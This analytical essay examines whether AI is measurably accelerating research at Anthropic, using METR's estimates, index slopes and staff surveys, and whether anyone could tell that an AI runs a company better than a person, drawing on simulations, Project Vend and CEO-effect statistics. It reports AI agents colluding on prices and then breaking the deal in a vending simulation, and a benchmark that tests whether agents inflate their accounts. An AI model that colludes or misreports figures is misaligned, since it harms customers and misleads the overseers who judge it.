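Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for the overall speed of research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development by the time it crosses this threshold.

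Anthropic said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and it held the same position in September. But by November it had written in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its investigation on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the line. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

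A system could clearly meet the threshold and still be unable to do research by itself. Anthropic's staff told METR that progress came mainly from people working with AI's help. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its successor without people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

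### Estimating progress without AI

Any figure for AI's contribution at Anthropic in 2026 rests on an estimate of what would have happened without Claude. One method starts with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one straight line to the older models and another to the newer ones, and divides the slope of the newer line by that of the older one.

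The result depends a lot on where the second line starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, reports two calculations Anthropic made earlier in 2026. When the second line starts at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Very few models came after either starting point, so one unusually good model could change the slope of the second line considerably.

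METR had more recent models to work with, including three that Anthropic hadn't released.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

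The first two figures come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the last two from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the low final figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' are.

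Something other than AI could have made the line steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which humans could have invented without AI's help. When METR considered other causes, it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

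That 80% affects whether Anthropic has met its threshold. Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 2. If AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2, so AI makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast, which is less than a doubling. As Cotra reads the policy, the doubling only has to be plausibly attributable to AI. Someone who took "attributable" to mean that AI must account for all of it would say that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold.

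The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had once sustained gains of 20 points a year on its index, a pace of 28.8 points a year would be only 1.4 times as fast.

### Asking the staff

The other method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them and estimate the effect on overall progress. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic employees was that they produced four times as much as they would without AI. By October, the average answer in informal Slack polls was about twelve times as much with the company's best internal model.

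METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because employees answered quickly and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In February, Anthropic had based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had also criticized that earlier survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research showing that people are bad at answering such questions.

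Even accurate answers about productivity would have to be converted into an estimate of overall progress. Anthropic claimed that doubling overall progress would take a productivity uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this as staff working about 40 times as fast, which it finds very hard to believe. It guesses that working about five times as fast would be enough.

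The gap between them is easier to see if we assume that making staff $x$ times as fast makes progress $x^a$ times as fast. Progress doubles at $x=40$ if $a$ is about 0.19, and at $x=5$ if $a$ is about 0.43. If staff really did work twelve times as fast in October, progress would be 1.6 times as fast with the first value of $a$ and 2.9 times as fast with the second. METR's figure of 1.9 lies between these, so we can't tell from it which conversion is right without first knowing how much faster the staff really worked.

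### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI is rapidly getting better at research. He argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had been flat. The same month, OpenAI reported that success rates on researchers' requests had generally risen. Both claims could be right if they concern different tasks. Researchers may also give agents harder requests as the agents improve, which could hold down success rates.

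Naam also used Claude to convert Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index to Epoch AI's public scale, and got a smaller jump. At least one older score in his chart doesn't match the public figure, so the conversion may contain errors. But Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that other outside estimates also put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and work by agents, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's index, since coding and work by agents matter more for speeding up AI research.

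thezvi accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. His reply is that the unreleased models rule this story out. It is a good reply if their scores are sound, but Naam and other outsiders can't test those models. METR itself warns that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and might exaggerate the real improvement.

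Outsiders can test public models on their own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks its staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although those two lead its capabilities index. This supports Naam's suspicion that benchmark scores overstate practical ability, but a model that falls short of Epoch's standard can still save employees a lot of time.

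### What outside evaluators could check

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They saw internal scores and data on computing and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews, but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

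Some of the measures would be fairly easy to audit. Evaluators could run the unreleased models on new tests that Anthropic had never seen, which would show whether the steeper line holds outside the company's own benchmarks. They could also check the R&D Automation Index by having people rate a random sample of work records without seeing the model's ratings. If people rated 400 records and put 26% at AL4, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, which is small enough to reveal whether the model's ratings are much too high, but not to detect an error of two or three points. Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who could read records that the company would never publish.

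The progress a laboratory would have made without AI is much harder to check, because no record of it exists. A laboratory could withhold AI from some randomly chosen projects for a few months, then compare them with the rest. Researchers who are used to working with AI would be unusually slow at first, which would exaggerate its contribution. The laboratory would also have to accept slower progress on those projects while its competitors continued as usual.

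According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested that laboratories publish how their models' perplexity improves over time and use it to monitor the pace of progress. Evaluators could check those scores, but perplexity misses gains from reasoning and can't show whether a person or an AI had the idea behind an improvement.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that details of what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising to publish Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy. His reason applies to the methods behind a new model, but much less to an audited total. Evaluators could publish the share of work that human raters put at AL4, with its margin of error, without revealing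 what the work was.

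## Whether anyone could tell that an AI runs a laboratory better

Altman's August 2025 criterion also requires the system to run OpenAI better than he does. This is harder to check than research ability, because the head of a laboratory makes many of the most important decisions only once. The job includes dividing computing power and staff among projects, hiring senior people, raising money, deciding when to release a model, and answering to a board and governments.

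| Part of the job | What someone could measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating computing power and staff | Results of the projects that got them | What the rejected projects would have achieved |
| Hiring | How well new staff do and how long they stay | How the rejected candidates would have done |
| Raising money | The amount and the terms | Whether another leader would have got better terms |
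| Releasing models | Revenue, and any harm that follows | What a different release date would have led to |
| Answering to a board and governments | Votes and approvals | Disputes that good relations prevented |

Investors might refuse to fund a laboratory because an AI runs it, however good its plans are. That should probably count against the AI, since a chief executive who can't raise money is failing at part of the job, whatever the reason.

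### Simulated companies

In a simulation, researchers can start the same company again under a different manager. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put AI agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs. A second version, by the evaluation company Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, but it calculated this figure and did not take it from a person's actual result.

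In a competitive version, three models ran rival vending machines on the same street and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Human managers could be prosecuted for agreeing on prices, but a score based on the final balance counts profit from such a deal the same as any other profit.

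Running a vending machine is very different from running a laboratory. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software start-up for 500 days. The AI starts with $1 million and no customers, and it sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer this from sales records and social media. Each of 16 models played three times.

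| Manager | Final cash in the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Fixed rules, without AI | $15.8 million | Not reported |

The other 13 models finished with less than they started with, even in their best runs. Reporting the best of three runs also overstates the models' performance, since a real company gets only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's most common result was bankruptcy, and its average was about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero.

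The fixed rules had an advantage too, because the researchers tried many versions in the simulator and kept the best, whereas the models had no such practice. Still, fixed rules also did fairly well in *CEO Arena* (2026), where eight models competed with a rule-based company across 27 simulated markets. The rule-based company never went bankrupt and came fourth of nine, despite losing about $47,000 on average.

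A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the simulation. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in *CEO-Bench* when they used their developers' coding tools instead of the researchers' simple program. A bad score may therefore be due more to the software than to the model's judgement.

More recent models have played Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), in which six AI agents run farms, roasters and shops in a coffee supply chain for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. *CoffeeBench* also tests whether agents inflate their accounts when they have targets to meet. This matters for Altman's criterion because an AI that ran a laboratory would help prepare the figures its board used to judge it.

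*AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded. Another test, TheAgentCompany, gives agents the tasks of ordinary employees at a simulated software firm. A chief executive delegates this work, so the test provides little evidence about how well an agent would do the chief executive's own job.

### Simulations with human players

*CEO-Bench* had no human players, so it can't show whether a model manages better than a person. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) included people. The player is the finance chief of a simulated lending company for 132 months. Each month the player can bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money or do nothing. Running out of cash ends the game with a score of zero.

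Two finance professionals kept the company in business throughout and scored $152 million on average. The best of eleven models, a small version of Qwen3.5, survived in 80% of its runs and scored $79 million. Fewer than a fifth of AI runs lasted to the end. The professionals updated the accounts in 94% of months. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and went bankrupt in every run.

But two people are a tiny sample, and they seem to be the same two experts who had checked the simulator's accounts, since the descriptions of their experience match. The score also rewards raising money much more than running a good lending business. It adds the company's remaining cash to five times its annual revenue, with a small deduction for requesting information, but it doesn't subtract debt or allow for shares sold to investors. About 90% of the professionals' score was cash, and they had raised $207 million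 from outside.

A simulation at Cambridge had many more human players and gave a different result. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, it ran from February to July 2024 with 344 participants, who each played the chief executive of a car company. TechSpot describes the players as students and senior executives from a South Asian bank. They had to raise the company's market value without getting fired by a virtual board.

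GPT-4o beat the top human players on nearly every measure. It overtook the best student's market share and profitability three rounds ahead, according to the researchers' article, quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?*. But Entrepreneur reports that the virtual board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the human players, because GPT-4o handled shocks such as a pandemic badly. Whether the AI or the humans did better therefore depends on whether profit or staying in the job matters more.

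The human players weren't car executives, so beating them is only weak evidence that an AI could beat one. One of the researchers also founded the company that made the game. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might handle the shocks better.

### Shops run by AI

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let AI run a real business. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock and set the prices, while people did the physical work. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius.

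The second phase went much better, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes several changes: newer models, better tools, a rule that Claudius must research prices before quoting them, and an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived. But Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash.

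The customers had also changed, because Anthropic's staff were getting tired of haggling. When Wall Street Journal reporters ran a similar test, the AI bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism.

Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and that the shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna later dismissed a worker who had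 been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

Luna was plainly a poor supervisor, but the loss is harder to interpret. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, and many new shops lose money at first. To find out whether Luna did worse than a person, Andon Labs would need a similar shop with a human manager, and preferably many shops of each kind. A short success is just as hard to interpret. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the first two weeks of an AI-run café in Stockholm, when some customers may have come out of curiosity.

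### How much a chief executive matters

Project Vend's profits improved after a chief executive arrived, but the chief executive may have caused none of the improvement. Management researchers face the same problem with human executives. They usually study return on assets, a company's annual profit as a percentage of the value of what it owns.

Researchers usually collect many companies' results over many years and estimate how much of the variation each influence accounts for. They first remove the effect of the calendar year, since a recession hurts almost every company, then the effects of the industry and the particular company. If a company would normally earn 6% in such conditions but earns about 8% throughout one executive's tenure, they credit that executive with about two percentage points. The "CEO effect" is the share of the total variation that these differences account for.

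Markus Fitza challenged these estimates in 2014. His data covered the 1,500 largest US firms from 1993 to 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015). He measured a CEO effect of 17.7%, then replaced the real profits with random numbers and repeated the analysis. Executives could not have influenced these numbers, but the method still produced an average CEO effect of 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

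The false effect arises because most executives stay for only a few years, and a few random numbers rarely average out exactly. One can even predict its size. In random data, each extra executive in the analysis accounts on average for one observation's share of the variation. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test on 20,348 annual results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. The expected false effect is

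$$\frac{3{,}627-1{,}399}{20{,}348}\approx 11\%,$$

which is what they found.

Fitza's correction subtracts the false effect from the measured one, which removes too much. All of the variation in the random data is noise, but only about half of the variation in real profits is, so the false effect should be roughly half as large in the real data. A standard correction reduced Quigley and Graffin's estimate from 18.0% to 13.0%. They preferred multilevel modelling, which gave 21.8% on the real data and 0.1% on the random data.

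That deals with luck that changes from year to year, but not with luck that lasts for an executive's whole tenure, such as inheriting a successful product. Quigley and Graffin concede this but argue that lasting luck should cancel out over many executives, because it hides real differences as often as it creates false ones.

But luck adds to the variation between executives even when it helps and hurts equally often. If executives' true contributions have a standard deviation of 3 points and lasting luck has one of 2, and the two are unrelated, the variances add to 9 + 4 = 13. The estimated CEO effect, measured as variance, is then 44% too large. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, maintained that the effect is mostly chance under more realistic assumptions about luck. Quigley et al. (2021) see growing evidence that the effect is meaningfully large.

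Quigley and Graffin's higher estimate implies that chief executives' contributions to return on assets have a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. With a CEO effect of 5%, it would be about 1.8 points. A 2-point advantage over the average executive would therefore be substantial but not extraordinary.

### 392 years on each side

Suppose an AI really does raise return on assets by 2 points a year. How much evidence would it take to show this? Let $d$ be the advantage and $s$ the standard deviation of yearly results. The number of independent company-years needed on each side is roughly

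$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. With $s=10$ and $d=2$,

$$n=\frac{2\times7.84\times100}{4}=392.$$

One laboratory provides only one company-year of data each year, and both chief executives can't run it at once. A standard deviation of 10 is realistic, since the figure in Quigley and Graffin's data is 13.7, or 7.6 without the most extreme results.

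| True advantage, in points | $s=7.6$ | $s=10$ | $s=13.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 227 | 392 | 736 |
| 5 | 37 | 63 | 118 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 30 |

Adjusting for the year, the industry and the company would reduce the required sample from 392 to about 125, which is still far too large for one laboratory. This estimate uses Quigley and Graffin's data, where the variation left after accounting for these factors and the CEO effect has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

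A larger advantage is much easier to detect. For an advantage of 20 points, the formula gives only four company-years on each side when $s=10$, although it is unreliable for samples that small. So a system that managed far better than any person might be recognisable within a few years. But Altman asked only for "better", and a small lead could go unnoticed for centuries.

Hundreds of companies could take part at the same time, but companies run by the same AI wouldn't be fully independent. Anthropic found that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, because both used the same underlying model. If results on the AI side have a correlation of just 0.05 with each other, 392 companies provide only as much information as

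$$\frac{392}{1+391\times0.05}\approx19$$

independent ones. Return on assets is also a poor measure for an AI laboratory, which may deliberately lose money for years while it develops future products.

Simulations can provide enough runs. Claude Fable 5's best run in *CEO-Bench* cost about $265 in model fees, so 392 such runs would cost about $104,000. But they would show only that the AI was good at running that simulated company. Chen and colleagues criticise *Vending-Bench* because another language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. Their own simulator avoids this by using fixed equations, but whoever wrote the equations decided how customers behave.

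### Shadow decisions

A laboratory could instead have an AI make "shadow decisions". Before the chief executive announces a choice, the AI receives the same documents and records what it would do. Years later, the board compares the two records. This test uses the laboratory's real problems, and it is safe and easy to run because nobody has to follow the AI's advice.

The main weakness is that the board sees only what followed from the executive's choice. Suppose the AI recommended delaying a release and the executive went ahead. If the release goes badly, the AI appears to have been right, but the delay might have let a competitor take most of the customers. If the two agree, the outcome doesn't show which of them has better judgement. The AI may also lack information that the executive picked up in conversation.

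*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment at INSEAD and Wharton that has a similar limitation. Researchers gave a human board and a simulated AI board the same business case. They can compare the two discussions directly, but they can't tell from them what would have happened if a company had followed either board's advice. An expert can grade the reasoning, but the grade has all the problems of expert judgement.

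Asking the executive and the AI for forecasts would partly solve this. Each could estimate the chance that a new product reaches its sales target, given the decision actually made, and the result would show whose estimate was closer. But good forecasting is only part of management, and an executive can also make a forecast come true by working harder on the product.

For small, reversible decisions, the laboratory could toss a coin whenever the AI and the executive disagreed to decide whose choice to follow. If the AI's choices succeed 60% of the time and the executive's 50%, detecting the difference with the same error rates as before would take about 385 disagreements settled in favor of each. That is feasible for minor requests for computing power, but no laboratory faces hundreds of comparable decisions about mergers or major releases.

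### Handing over authority

A board that appointed an AI as chief executive would know the company well and would have much more to lose by being wrong than an outside judge would. If many boards did this and kept the AI in charge through bad years, that would be fairly strong evidence that they thought it managed better than a person would.

But a board may also appoint an AI because it is cheaper. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic likewise noted that companies could adopt AI managers once they were competitive with people at a lower cost. Suppose a company with $1 billion of assets pays its chief executive $20 million a year. An AI that cost almost nothing, but whose decisions earned one percentage point less on those assets, would lose the company $10 million a year and save it nearly $20 million in pay, so the board would be right to appoint it even though it was the worse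 manager.

Fashion and publicity can have the same effect. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's national wealth fund made an AI system called SKAI a voting director. This shows that an institution will give an AI formal power, but it doesn't show that the AI votes well. In a poll of 500 chief executives, 94% thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their board members, which is a low standard because it compares the AI with the weakest director.

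Andon Labs put Luna in charge to find out where AI managers fail, so the appointment doesn't show whether the company expected Luna to do better than a person. After four months, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the experiment showed that businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

Boards could also make the opposite mistake and keep a human in charge after an AI had become better. Directors may fear lawsuits, or want somebody they can question and dismiss.
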